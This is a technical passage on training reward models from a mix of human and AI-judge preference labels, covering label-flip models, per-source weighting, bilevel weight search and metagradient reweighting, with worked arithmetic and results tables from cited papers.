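Suppose the stronger model wins 58% of the time in the human labels and 54.5% in the AI labels, on similar prompts. Its leads over 50% are 8 and 4.5 points. Dividing the first by the second cancels μ and gives a human-to-AI weight ratio of about 1.8 (own derivation). The estimate is wrong if the AI judge favours one model's style, as it may when the judge is one of the two models.

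### The cost of a wrong estimate

Suppose that people really flip 10% of labels and the judge 27.5%, and that error-free labels would favour A by 80 to 20. The correct score gap is 1.39. The table shows the gaps that the noisy-label loss or the unbiased correction would produce under three assumptions that all fit an agreement rate of 68% (own arithmetic):

| Assumed flip rates (human, AI) | Gap on a topic with only human labels | Gap on a topic with only AI labels |
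|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.32 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 0.10 and 0.275 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 and 0.20 | 2.20 | 0.97 |

Treating the human labels as perfect leaves the gaps too small on human-labelled topics and makes them too large on AI-labelled topics. Assuming equal error rates does the opposite. If error-free labels favoured A by 90 to 10, there would be no finite best gap with the overestimated rates in the first and third rows.

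Underestimating a single flip rate is safer than overestimating it. But if the two sources' estimated rates must match a fixed agreement rate, lowering one raises the other. A cautious developer should therefore lower both, even though the two rates then no longer account for all of the disagreement.

Source weights are much less sensitive to errors in the estimated flip rates. With 45,000 human and 110,000 AI labels and the same true flip rates, the best weight ratio makes the data equivalent to about 51,100 error-free labels for telling which response wins a near-tie. A ratio of 2.8 lowers that to 48,900, and equal weights lower it to 47,200 (own arithmetic). If the developer can't estimate the flip rates accurately, weighting is the safer choice.

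### Errors that concentrate on near-ties

A constant flip rate implies that a source is as likely to mislabel an obvious comparison as a close one. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, set this model beside one in which mistakes become rarer as the better response's lead grows. For source k, the second model gives

P(source k picks A) = σ(β_k d),

where d is the true score gap between A and B, and β_k is the source's sensitivity to it. At β_k = 0 the source guesses, and at β_k = 1 it follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

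For near-ties, a sensitivity of β_k has the same effect as a flip rate with 1 − 2e = β_k. The two models differ when one response is clearly better (own arithmetic):

| True gap d | Picks A, error-free source | Picks A, flip rate 0.25 | Picks A, sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 75% | 95% |

A developer can tell the error models apart by giving each source some comparisons with an obvious winner. If the source still gets a quarter of them wrong, its errors look like flips at a constant rate, and if it gets nearly all of them right, its errors are probably concentrated on near-ties.

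Zhu and colleagues also derive how flips bias the training gradient. With the Bradley-Terry loss, their result simplifies because l(−D) = l(D) + D. A flip probability of η adds η to the expected gradient with respect to D, which pushes the two scores together (own derivation). At a true gap of 6, this push is 0.25 for the source with a constant flip rate and only 0.05 for the source with sensitivity 0.5.

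To allow for errors on near-ties, the developer multiplies the reward difference by the source's sensitivity inside the loss:

loss = −log σ(β_k D).

A source weight w_k multiplies the loss instead. When the model scores both responses equally, the gradient has size β_k/2 with a sensitivity and w_k/2 with a weight, so equal values have the same effect. But the two methods lead to different score gaps, because a weight changes only how much a source counts in the compromise between sources, while a sensitivity also changes the gap its labels imply. If an AI judge with sensitivity 0.5 prefers A 73% of the time, its labels imply a gap of 2, the same as labels from humans with sensitivity 1 who prefer A 88% of the time.

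Pooling the 45,000 human and 110,000 AI labels gives a gap of 1.23. Doubling the weight of the human labels raises it to 1.38, and using the sensitivities recovers the full gap of 2 (own arithmetic, assuming a human sensitivity of 1).

The developer has to learn the sensitivities together with the rewards, but the labels alone don't determine the scale of either. Doubling every reward difference and halving every sensitivity leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) solves this by fixing part of the sensitivity in advance. In its model, an annotator's sensitivity depends on contextual information, such as age, and may be zero or negative.

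Their loss is convex in the reward parameters when the sensitivities are fixed, and in the sensitivity parameters when the rewards are fixed, but not in both together, so they alternate between gradient steps on each. To prove that this finds the right values, they assume that rewards are linear in known features and that training starts close enough to the answer.

With two sources, the simplest approach is to set β_H to 1 and learn β_A. If people's true sensitivity is lower than 1, every score gap shrinks by the same factor. Unlike the uneven shrinkage from constant flips, this leaves the ranking unchanged, and rescaling the penalty in reinforcement learning exactly offsets it (own derivation).

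### Sources that prefer the worse response

A source with a negative sensitivity tends to pick the worse response, so its labels become useful once reversed. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn one signed coefficient for each source along with a shared reward model. A positive coefficient keeps the source's labels as given, a coefficient near zero gives them little or no weight, and a negative one reverses them. Besides the labels themselves, the method needs only a record of which source gave each one, and no two sources have to label the same comparison.

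A label that matches the current rewards (D > 0) raises its source's coefficient β_k, and one that contradicts them lowers it, because the gradient of −log σ(β_k D) with respect to β_k is −D σ(−β_k D). The estimate of each source's reliability therefore depends on rewards that the model is still learning from those same sources.

Multiplying every reward and every coefficient by −1 leaves all the products β_k D unchanged, so a model that ranks every response backwards fits the labels just as well as the correct one. To address this, Hosseini and colleagues start with all rewards at zero and the same coefficient for every source. The first training step is then equivalent to pooling their labels, so the majority of sources determines the direction of the ranking.

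They tested the method in simulations with four labellers, each of whom compared 256 pairs that no one else had labelled. The table shows how often the learned rewards pointed the right way over 200 runs:

| Labellers | Rewards start at zero | Large random initial rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

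With smaller random starting rewards, about the size a typical small network begins with, the method still found the right direction at least 92% of the time when most labellers were reliable. In simulations with ten labellers, it was right about 99% of the time if reliable labellers outnumbered reversed ones, and near chance when the two groups were equal. On four simulated control tasks, policies trained with the method outperformed those from PEBBLE, a standard method that weights all labels equally, but none of the tests used language.

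With one human source and one AI judge, there is no majority of sources to set the direction. If the two conflicted, the first step would follow whichever source supplied more labels, which in most mixtures is the AI judge. Fixing the human coefficient at a positive value removes the ambiguity (own derivation).

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that the labels determine the rewards and coefficients, up to shifting and rescaling, if the sources are linked by comparisons they have labelled in common. Their experiments don't meet this condition, and neither do Driss and colleagues' mixtures. In both cases, the sources are connected only through the shared reward model, which the proof doesn't cover.

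AI judges that people would consider using rarely have reversed preferences on every topic, but they may on some. In one simulation, a labeller reversed its preferences only 25% or 50% of the time, and its learned coefficient was near zero or slightly positive. A single coefficient for an AI judge would similarly average over topics where the judge is reliable and topics where it isn't.

A separate coefficient for each topic could reverse the judge's labels where it usually disagrees with people. In the earlier example, people prefer the short answer 60% of the time and the judge chooses it 30% of the time, which gives a coefficient of about −2.1 (own arithmetic). But this judge is biased toward long answers, so on comparisons in the same topic where the long answer is better, its labels would be correct and the negative coefficient would reverse them. A flip model has to take the responses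 themselves into account to handle this kind of bias.

### Flip rates that depend on the responses

Xu and colleagues give every comparison its own flip rate and use it in the noisy-label loss. If these rates were completely free, the model could explain away any label it disagreed with by calling it a flip. They therefore calculate each rate by logistic regression from six features of the two responses:

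- their average length and the difference in length;
- their average log-probability under the model being trained and the difference between the two;
- their average DPO reward and the difference between the two.

Training starts by warming up the flip model, then alternates between updating the flip model and the language model. When the estimated flip rate exceeds one half, the loss treats the label as reversed. The warm-up matters because a poor flip model can reverse correct labels. In one setting on HH_Golden, a dialogue dataset, with 20% of labels flipped, the warm-up raised accuracy from 85.0% to 98.6%.

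In Xu and colleagues' Pythia-1B test on UltraFeedback, the flip probabilities came from a random logistic model of the same kind of features, and every label with a probability above 0.8 was reversed. Accuracy on clean labels was:

| Labels flipped | Standard DPO | Xu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% |

With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% of labels flipped, the method scored 78.9%, compared with 65.0% for standard DPO. Without added flips, it was more accurate than standard DPO on UltraFeedback, but its responses beat the starting model's 66.9% of the time, about the same as standard DPO's 67.0%.

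These tests favour the method because the flips followed a fixed rule that its flip model could largely learn. Even when Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving the flip model only the length features when they added flips, accuracy was slightly higher at 40% flips than at 20%. Mistakes by real annotators and AI judges are unlikely to be as predictable. The proof that the flip model converges assumes the preference model is already correct, so it doesn't show that the two can be learned together from scratch.

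The method doesn't use the source of a label, though a developer could add it as another feature. A bigger obstacle for AI labels is that all six features stay the same when the two responses are swapped. The flip model can therefore learn that errors are common when the lengths differ greatly, but not that they are common only when the shorter response is better.

Capturing this bias requires two flip rates (own derivation). Let e_S be the chance of an error when the short answer is correct, and e_L the chance when the long one is. If people prefer the short answer with probability P, the judge picks it with probability

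q = (1 − e_S)P + e_L(1 − P).

With e_S = 0.5 and e_L = 0, a human preference of 60% for the short answer becomes 30%, as in the earlier example. If both rates were known, using the negative log of the predicted probability of the judge's label as the loss would recover P. But rates of 0.6 and 0.15 also turn 60% into 30%, so the developer can't determine the rates from the judge's labels alone. The developer also needs trusted human labels on some of the same comparisons, including enough where the short answer is better and enough where the long one is.

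### Why noise estimates for public datasets can be misleading

Published estimates of label noise might seem to offer a way around this work. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, report the share of labels in five public datasets that Cleanlab, a software tool for finding label errors, flagged as suspect:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
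|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

If the HelpSteer and UltraFeedback figures were the flip rates of people and AI judges in general, the two would agree about 91% of the time, and the best weight ratio would be 1.06 (own arithmetic). Agreement on Arena is much lower, at 68%. The datasets differ, and there are also good reasons to expect the flagged share to be lower than the rate of disagreement.

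Cleanlab flags a label when a trained model confidently predicts a different one, so it rarely flags labels on close calls. Suppose opinion splits 60 to 40 on half of all comparisons and 95 to 5 on the rest. Two people who make no mistakes would disagree 29% of the time. A tool that flagged only the minority labels on the 95-to-5 comparisons would flag 2.5% of all labels (own arithmetic).

Consistent bias is also hard to detect this way. If a judge always prefers long answers, a model trained on its labels will learn to predict that preference, so the biased labels won't look like errors. A low estimated error rate for an AI-labelled dataset may therefore mean that the judge is consistent, not that it agrees with people.

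The estimates are also for ratings of single responses, not comparisons. Pan and colleagues turned each dataset's scores into high and low labels before training, so two responses on the same side of the threshold get the same label even if their scores differ. The very high figures for HH-RLHF and SHP may have a related cause. These datasets record which response won, so a good response that lost to a better one could count as bad when labelled on its own.

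Pan and colleagues use Cleanlab's estimate to decide how many labels their training method should leave out. The method uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. One set pairs the responses with their recorded labels, and the other pairs them with the model's predictions. The distance between two points is larger if the responses have different meanings or if the label and prediction disagree. A label that conflicts with the predictions for similar responses is therefore far from any good match, so the method drops the data with the largest distances and trains on the rest.

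They tested it on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF after flipping 20% of the training labels. Compared with ordinary training, the average squared prediction error fell from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing method came close, at 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. A chatbot based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained with the resulting reward model also gave safer responses on three tests of harmful requests, including HarmBench, where it scored 0.745 instead of 0.727.

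The method does not use information about where labels came from, which could be a problem in a mixed dataset. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on correct labels being more consistent with one another than wrong ones. If an AI judge that consistently favours long answers supplies 71% of the labels, the human labels that favour short answers will look like outliers, and the method may discard them.

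## Learning one weight per source from human-labelled validation data

The rules for fixed weights depend on flip rates or biases that developers rarely know. Instead of estimating these, a developer with some trusted human labels can train with several different weights and keep the weights whose model best predicts human preferences.

### The two-level problem

The developer starts by keeping a target set of human-labelled comparisons out of the training data. Many papers call it validation data or metadata. Write V(θ) for the average Bradley-Terry loss on the target set of a model with parameters θ. The developer wants the weights w that minimise

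V(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) minimises Σ_k w_k (n_k/N) L_k(θ).

The first half of this line is a search over the weights, and the second half is ordinary weighted training. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because testing each candidate set of weights in the outer problem requires solving the inner problem of training a model.

The target comparisons have to be different from the human comparisons in the training set. A model trained on the human labels alone has the lowest possible loss on those labels, so a search that measured V on them would always give the AI labels a weight of zero (own derivation). On new human comparisons, that model's loss also includes errors from overfitting to a limited sample. AI labels can reduce those errors, so the search can give them some weight as long as their bias doesn't add more loss than they remove.

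### With two sources, a sweep is enough

With one human source and one AI judge, the only unknown is the weight ratio r. The test suggested for fixed weights compares six settings on the target set, five with ratios from 1 to 16 and one with human labels alone. With three random seeds each, that makes 18 training runs.

The harder part is having enough target comparisons to tell the settings apart. Suppose two models pick different responses on a share f of the target comparisons. One of them is right each time, so with m comparisons the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about √(f/m). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 7.85 f/δ² comparisons. The table uses f = 9%, as in the earlier example where two models differed on 180 of 2,000 comparisons (own arithmetic):

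| True difference in accuracy | Target comparisons needed | If people flip 10% of target labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 440 | 690 |
| 2 points | 1,770 | 2,760 |
| 1 point | 7,070 | 11,000 |
| 0.5 points | 28,300 | 44,200 |

Some of the gains from choosing the best ratio are small. In the random-flip example, the best ratio, 2.8, made the data equivalent to 59,300 error-free labels, compared with 46,200 for pooling. If every doubling of the data added 2 points of accuracy, the best ratio would beat pooling by 0.7 points, and confirming that would take about 14,000 target comparisons. Telling a ratio of 2.8 from a ratio of 5 would take well over 100,000 (own arithmetic), but a developer who picked 5 by mistake would lose only about 0.1 points. A sweep is good at catching a badly wrong ratio, such as one that lets a biased judge's labels outweigh human labels.

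A small target set also makes the best-scoring setting look better than it is. If all six settings were equally good and the developer had 500 target comparisons, the best of them would look about 1.2 points better than the average by luck alone (own arithmetic, with f = 9%). The developer therefore needs a separate test set to measure the gain. Accuracy should change smoothly with r, so fitting a curve through all the results is safer than picking the setting with the highest measured accuracy.

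The target loss V is usually more sensitive than accuracy because it changes whenever a score gap changes, even if the model still prefers the same response. But a weight can lower V just by widening gaps that were too small. If only the ranking matters, the developer can rescale each model's scores with a temperature before comparing losses.

Running the sweep on a smaller model saves money, and some evidence suggests that the result carries over to larger models. In *ScaleBiO*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) learned source weights for instruction data with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and reused them for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model scored 8.05 on MT-Bench, a test of 80 conversations marked out of 10, compared with 7.85 for uniform weights. The learned weights varied much more between model families than within them.

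Running the sweep on less data is riskier because the best ratio for a biased judge grows with the number of AI labels. A judge whose best ratio is 51 on the full dataset would have a best ratio of only 6 on a tenth of it (own arithmetic).

### The gradient when there are many sources

A sweep quickly becomes impractical as sources are added. Trying five values for each ratio would take 25 settings for three sources, 3,125 for six, and more than 700 billion for the 18 sources in one of the *ScaleBiO* experiments. The alternative is to calculate how V changes with each weight and adjust all the weights together.

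Let g_k be the gradient of source k's average loss and g_V the gradient of the target loss. At the end of training, the weighted gradients cancel:

Σ_k w_k (n_k/N) g_k = 0.

Now raise w_k slightly. The parameters have to move until the sum is zero again. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Differentiating the equation with respect to w_k gives

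(n_k/N) g_k + H (dθ*/dw_k) = 0, so dθ*/dw_k = −(n_k/N) H⁻¹ g_k.

By the chain rule, the target loss then changes at the rate

dV/dw_k = −(n_k/N) g_V · H⁻¹ g_k.

The dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, derive the same expression with one weight for each training example. Multiplying each derivative by w_k and summing gives zero, because the weighted gradients sum to zero. Only the ratios between the weights therefore matter, and multiplying them all by the same factor has no effect (own derivation).

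Computing the exact formula is infeasible for a language model. Every update of the weights requires a fully trained model, and H has a billion rows and a billion columns if the model has a billion parameters.

The usual shortcut looks only one training step ahead. Starting from the current parameters θ, a step with learning rate η leads to

θ′ = θ − η Σ_k w_k (n_k/N) g_k.

Differentiating V(θ′) with respect to w_k gives

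dV(θ′)/dw_k = −η (n_k/N) g_V · g_k,

where g_V is now the target gradient at θ′. The learning rate has replaced the inverse Hessian. If a source's gradient points in broadly the same direction as the target gradient, the dot product is positive, and giving that source more weight lowers the target loss.

The developer can estimate the dot products without computing a separate gradient for each source. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, shift the parameters a tiny distance along g_V, then the same distance from the starting point in the opposite direction, and measure how much each training example's loss changes between the two points. Dividing that change by the distance between the points, in units of g_V, approximates the dot product of g_V and the example's gradient. Averaging these estimates within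 each source would give the dot products for all the sources with two extra forward passes.

### One update with a human source and an AI source

Imagine a reward model with two parameters, one for how much it values correctness and one for how much it values length. A negative gradient component means that training raises that parameter. The numbers are invented:

| Source of the gradient | Correctness | Length | Dot product with target gradient |
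|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| AI labels | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.03 |
| Target set | −0.5 | 0.3 | |

Both sources teach the model to value correctness. The AI labels also teach it to value length, which counts against a response in the target set, so the dot product for the AI labels is only (−0.5)(−0.3) + (0.3)(−0.4) = 0.03.

Both products are positive, so the rule would raise both weights. As with fixed weights, that would partly act as a higher learning rate, so the developer should rescale the weights after each update. One method is to multiply each source's share of the loss by the exponential of its product and then divide by the total. Starting from pooling, with a human share of 29%, the new human share is

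0.29 × e^0.26 / (0.29 × e^0.26 + 0.71 × e^0.03) = 0.34.

The weight ratio r has gone from 1 to 1.26 (own arithmetic, with a step size of 1 for the weights).

Looking only one step ahead can give a source's product the wrong sign. Suppose the training loss has a curvature of 0.25 in the correctness direction and 0.1 in the length direction. Using the inverse Hessian at this point divides the correctness terms by 0.25 and the length terms by 0.1, which changes the human product to 1.4 and the AI product to −0.6 (own arithmetic). The loss is flatter in the length direction, so over a long training run the AI labels would push the model further that way than their first step suggests. A judge's bias can easily have this effect, because a weak but steady push adds up. Differentiating through a longer stretch of training reduces the problem but takes more compute.

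### From example weights to source weights

Ren and colleagues made the one-step rule well known in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018). They gave each example in the current batch a weight, set it to zero if the example's gradient opposed the gradient on a small clean set, and rescaled the rest. A single example's gradient is a noisy estimate of its value, and the weights were discarded after each batch, so they couldn't inform the next.

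Meta-Weight-Net, which Shu and colleagues published in 2019, instead learns a function that takes an example's loss and returns its weight, as Qu and colleagues describe it. The number of quantities to learn therefore no longer grows with the dataset. A later version, CMW-Net, learns functions that also account for an example's class. A developer with mixed preference labels could similarly learn one function for human labels and another for AI labels. With a single function, a human label that corrects the model's bias towards long answers and an AI label that is wrong would get the same weight whenever their losses were equal.

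*ScaleBiO* goes back to using a plain number as the weight for each source, and makes the search for these weights feasible for large models. It trains two copies of the model. The plain copy learns from the weighted training data, and the guided copy learns from the same data and, more weakly, from the target set. A source gains weight if the guided copy has a lower loss on it than the plain copy, because learning from the target set has then also improved the model's predictions for that source.

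This comparison approximates the exact gradient without computing a Hessian. If the guided copy's objective weights the training loss α times as heavily as the target loss, and α is large, the two copies' parameters differ by about −H⁻¹g_V/α. Their losses on source k therefore differ by about −g_V · H⁻¹g_k/α, which is the exact formula apart from constants (own derivation).

Pan, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on instruction data, which consists of prompts with example answers instead of comparisons. In one experiment, they learned weights for 18 sources with 4.2 million examples in total, drew 10,000 examples according to the weights and trained three models on them. In another, they drew 20,000 examples from ten sources and tested the models on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems:

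| Model | MT-Bench, uniform | MT-Bench, learned | GSM8K, uniform | GSM8K, learned | MATH, uniform | MATH, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.11 | 7.12 | 53.6% | 56.2% | 14.2% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 6.66 | 7.76 | 65.0% | 74.1% | 36.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.31 | 7.51 | 56.3% | 59.4% | 24.8% | 30.0% |

With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, learned weights raised GSM8K accuracy from 78.1% to 87.1% and MATH accuracy from 54.0% to 59.8%.

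The MT-Bench gains over uniform weights are large partly because uniform weights were a weak baseline. The 18 sources were deliberately chosen to include data with little relevance to the test, such as multilingual conversations. The gains on MT-Bench were only 0.13 to 0.42 points over RHO-LOSS, a method that selects examples by how much a model can still learn from them. A mixture of human and AI labels on similar prompts has no such irrelevant data to remove, so reweighting it will probably help less.

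### When the weights collapse

*ScaleBiO* updates the weights and the model together, because training a model to completion each time the weights change would take too much compute. Ivanova and Ablin show how updating both together can go wrong.

A small regression experiment used 500 training points from two clusters that followed different rules, and 100 target points from one of those clusters. Solving the inner problem exactly at every step gave nearly equal weights to the training points in the matching cluster and almost none to the others. Joint training also favoured the matching cluster at first, but it kept concentrating the weight until only a few points had any. The final model learned from those few points and was much less accurate.

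Their second experiment used 8,000 images of handwritten digits, 90% of them with wrong labels. They varied the ratio of the weights' learning rate to the model's. When the weights moved too slowly, they stayed almost uniform and the model was right about 10% of the time. For ratios between 0.1 and 100, the method picked out the correct labels and came close to the accuracy of a model trained on the 800 clean images alone, though a ratio of 0.1 took roughly 1,000 times as long as a ratio of 100. At higher ratios the weights became extremely sparse, until a single image had all the weight.

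The update in the two-parameter example shows why this happens. If the gradients stayed the same, every update would multiply r by 1.26, so r would be 10 after 10 updates and about 100 after 20 (own arithmetic). In a well-run search, the model changes in response to the new weights, which changes the gradients, and r settles. If the weights move much faster than the model, they keep shifting towards whichever source is ahead at that moment. With two sources, training would then ignore either the AI labels or the human ones.

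The collapse can be hard to notice from the jointly trained model, because that model learned from many examples before the weights shrank. In the digit experiment, it was far more accurate than a model trained only on the one image that kept its weight. So a developer should train a new model from scratch with the final weights and compare it with one trained on the pooled data. A sweep does this automatically, which is a good reason to prefer a sweep when there are only two sources.

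### Learning weights without a clean target set

Qu and colleagues tried to do without trusted labels. Their method trains a chatbot with DPO and weights each comparison by a learned function of the two responses' rewards. To judge the weights, it translates a prompt from English to Chinese and back, leaves the two responses unchanged, and checks whether the model still prefers the same one. This check uses only comparisons where the model gives its preferred response a probability of at least 60%. The method adjusts the weights so that the model prefers the same response under the reworded prompt as under the original.

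They trained Llama-2-7B for one pass over two human-labelled datasets, Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue, after flipping 20% to 40% of the labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 compared the answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained by unweighted DPO on the same flipped labels. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. The table gives wins over unweighted DPO in per cent:

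| Dataset and flips | Learned, no clean set | Learned, clean set | Fixed rule | Noise correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 61.6 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| Summaries, 30% | 61.1 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 53.6 |
| Summaries, 40% | 61.1 | 62.6 | 49.4 | 52.4 |
| Dialogue, 20% | 65.1 | 58.9 | 62.6 | 44.5 |
| Dialogue, 30% | 74.0 | 73.4 | 63.9 | 49.9 |
| Dialogue, 40% | 40.6 | 39.0 | 37.5 | 41.4 |

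A win rate below 50% can still be an improvement because ties were common. In the bottom row, the method without a clean set won 40.6% of the comparisons and lost 16.6% (own arithmetic).

The fixed rule needs no search, because it sets each comparison's weight to σ(D), the model's probability for the label. It comes within three points of the learned weights in only two of the six rows, but its lead over unweighted DPO, measured as wins minus losses, is at least 73% of theirs in every row (own arithmetic). Much of the gain therefore comes from giving more weight to labels the model already rates as likely. That is reasonable for random flips, which a model can often identify once it has learned from the correct majority. Like Cleanlab, the rule fails for a judge with a consistent bias, because the model learns the bias too.

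The translation check has the same weakness. Consistency is evidence that a preference is stable, but people may still disagree with it. For example, a reward model that favours long answers will favour the long answer to both the original and the reworded prompt, so it passes. In Qu and colleagues' own check, which used a model trained on the unflipped data, the confident preferences matched the dataset's labels 82.7% of the time for summaries and 75.6% for dialogue.

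The clean set did worse at 20% flips. Qu and colleagues suggest it may have been too small to represent the whole dataset, with 256 comparisons for summaries and 512 for dialogue. All the results come from one random seed, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

Their theory also confirms a limit already described for fixed weights. Recovering people's preferences from a biased judge requires weighting its labels differently in each direction, so even the best source weights can only reduce the judge's influence.

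### What belongs in the target set

The quality of learned weights depends on the target set, above all on its labels. Suppose an AI judge had labelled the target set in the two-parameter example, so that the target gradient equalled the AI gradient. The products would be 0.04 for human labels and 0.25 for AI labels, and the update would lower r from 1 to 0.81. With a mixed target set, the update would favour the AI source once the judge supplied more than about 52% of the target labels (own arithmetic).

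Light AI cleaning can have a similar effect. Qu and colleagues built their clean set by asking three language models to check each label and reversing it when all three disagreed. If the three models share a preference for long answers, the reversals turn some correct human labels into biased ones.

A source's learned weight also depends on its prompts. Pan, Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 40,000 Chinese and 40,000 English examples, with a target set that was 60% Chinese. The method learned weights close to 60% for Chinese and 40% for English. These matched the target's language mix, as they had hoped, but didn't measure which examples were better. Suppose that in a preference dataset most of the AI labels are on coding prompts, most of the human labels are on everyday questions, and the target set is mainly about coding. The AI source will gain weight for covering the right topic,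 even if people would have labelled the coding comparisons more accurately.

The theorem behind Qu and colleagues' method excludes this case by assuming that every kind of comparison, whatever its correct label, can appear in both the training set and the target set. A developer can come closer to meeting this assumption by drawing the target prompts from the same pool as the training prompts, or by learning a separate ratio for each large topic. Driss and colleagues' mixtures largely avoid the problem because their human and Gemini comparisons came at random from one pool.

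Learning more weights also requires more target labels. By a standard approximation for maximum likelihood, fitting p free parameters to m labels makes the average loss on those labels about p/m lower than the loss on new ones. With 500 target comparisons, this gap is 0.002 for two sources, which have one free ratio, and 0.034 for 18 sources, which have 17 (own arithmetic). A well-calibrated model that is always 75% sure has a loss of 0.56, so a gap of 0.034 is large enough to hide a real difference.

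People may also want several things from a reward model at once, and the best weights for one may be wrong for another. Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026) address this in *A Tale of Two Problems* by using a separate target set for each criterion. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their three training sources had the same prompts and responses, so differences in topic couldn't affect the weights. One source was labelled with the coherence scores, one with the verbosity scores and one with random numbers.

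The developer states how much each of the five criteria matters, and the method looks for source weights that make the largest of the five weighted losses as small as possible. Zhang and colleagues varied those priorities to produce a range of reward models. On their measure of how well a method covers the five criteria, their method scored 36% to 67% higher than three other multi-objective algorithms. They did not compare it with uniform weights, so the experiment can't show whether learning the weights beats pooling. The experiment also used a small network that predicted scores, and a reward model trained on comparisons might behave differently.

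With one human source and one AI judge, the developer has only one ratio of weights to set, however many criteria they have. If the judge is reliable on correctness but biased on length, any ratio that makes good use of its judgments of correctness also lets in too much of its length bias.

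## Learning a weight for every comparison by differentiating through training

If each comparison has its own weight, training can treat an AI judge's sound verdicts and its biased ones differently. Qu and colleagues derive the effect on the reward model. Suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability q, and the loss gives weight w_A to its labels for A and w_B to its labels for B. A flexible model then learns the score gap

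d = log(q / (1 − q)) + log(w_A / w_B).

In the running example, the judge picks the short answer 30% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The first term is −0.85, and the weights found earlier, 2 for the short answer and 0.57 for the long one, add 1.25. The total is 0.4, which matches people's 60 to 40 split (own arithmetic). But if the judge never picks the short answer on some kind of comparison, none of its labels favor that answer, so there is nothing to weight up and only human labels can supply the missing preference.

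Driss and colleagues learn individual weights for as many as 155,000 comparisons at once and test the method on a mix of human and AI labels.

### Differentiating through a training run

The method relies on metagradients, which measure how much the loss on the target set would change if one comparison's weight rose slightly and the training run were repeated. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to compute metagradients exactly for large models.

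Plain gradient descent shows what the calculation involves. Suppose comparison i appears at step t of a run with T steps. Raising its weight moves the parameters a little further along −g_i, where g_i is the gradient of its loss. Each later step shrinks that shift by an amount that depends on the curvature H. With learning rate η and target gradient g_V, the metagradient is

dV/dw_i = −η g_V · (I − ηH)^(T − t) g_i,

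where I is the identity matrix (own derivation, assuming constant curvature). One-step reweighting leaves out the middle factor, which accounts for later training.

That factor can change the sign of the dot product. In the earlier example with one parameter for correctness and one for length, the dot product for AI labels was 0.03, so the one-step rule raised their weight. With a learning rate of 0.2 and the same curvatures as before, each later step keeps 95% of an earlier change to the correctness parameter and 98% of a change to the length parameter. After 20 more steps, the AI product falls to −0.03, while the human product is still positive at 0.11. The AI product is already negative after eight steps. These figures are my own arithmetic and assume the target gradient stays fixed.

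Differentiating through training takes a lot of memory because ordinary software for computing gradients stores every intermediate result. This requires terabytes even for a small model that classifies handwritten digits. Engstrom and colleagues instead save a few snapshots of the run and recreate the states in between by training again from the nearest snapshot. For a run of T steps, their algorithm, REPLAY, keeps about k log_k(T) snapshots, where k is a constant the developer chooses, and runs training 1 + log_k(T) times. With k = 11, a run of 121 steps needs about 22 snapshots and three times the usual training (own arithmetic).

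A metagradient can be useless even when it is exact. With standard training routines, Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite values because tiny changes to the setup had abrupt effects on the final model. For an image classifier, they reduced the problem by widening the network and scaling down its outputs, among other changes. These changes slightly lowered its accuracy.

### The training loop

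Driss and colleagues divide each pass over the training data into segments, usually ten. With 155,000 comparisons and 128 per step, a segment has about 121 steps and 15,500 comparisons (own arithmetic). The procedure is:

1. Set every weight to 1, so that training begins as ordinary pooling.
2. Train the model on one segment with the current weights.
3. Measure the loss on the target set and compute its metagradient for the weights of the comparisons in that segment.
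4. Raise the weights that would lower the target loss, and lower the weights that would increase it.
5. Continue to the next segment. After the last one, return the model to its starting parameters, keep the weights and begin another pass.

Most of their searches make 5 to 15 passes. Working in segments saves computation but leaves out how a comparison affects training after its segment ends.

Several of the runs use only the sign of each metagradient and move the weight by a fixed 0.1. Each comparison falls in one segment, so its weight moves once per pass. If nothing rescales the weights, a weight that starts at 1 stays between 0 and 2 through ten passes (own arithmetic). In Ivanova and Ablin's experiments the weights collapsed onto a few examples, and the fixed step makes that hard.

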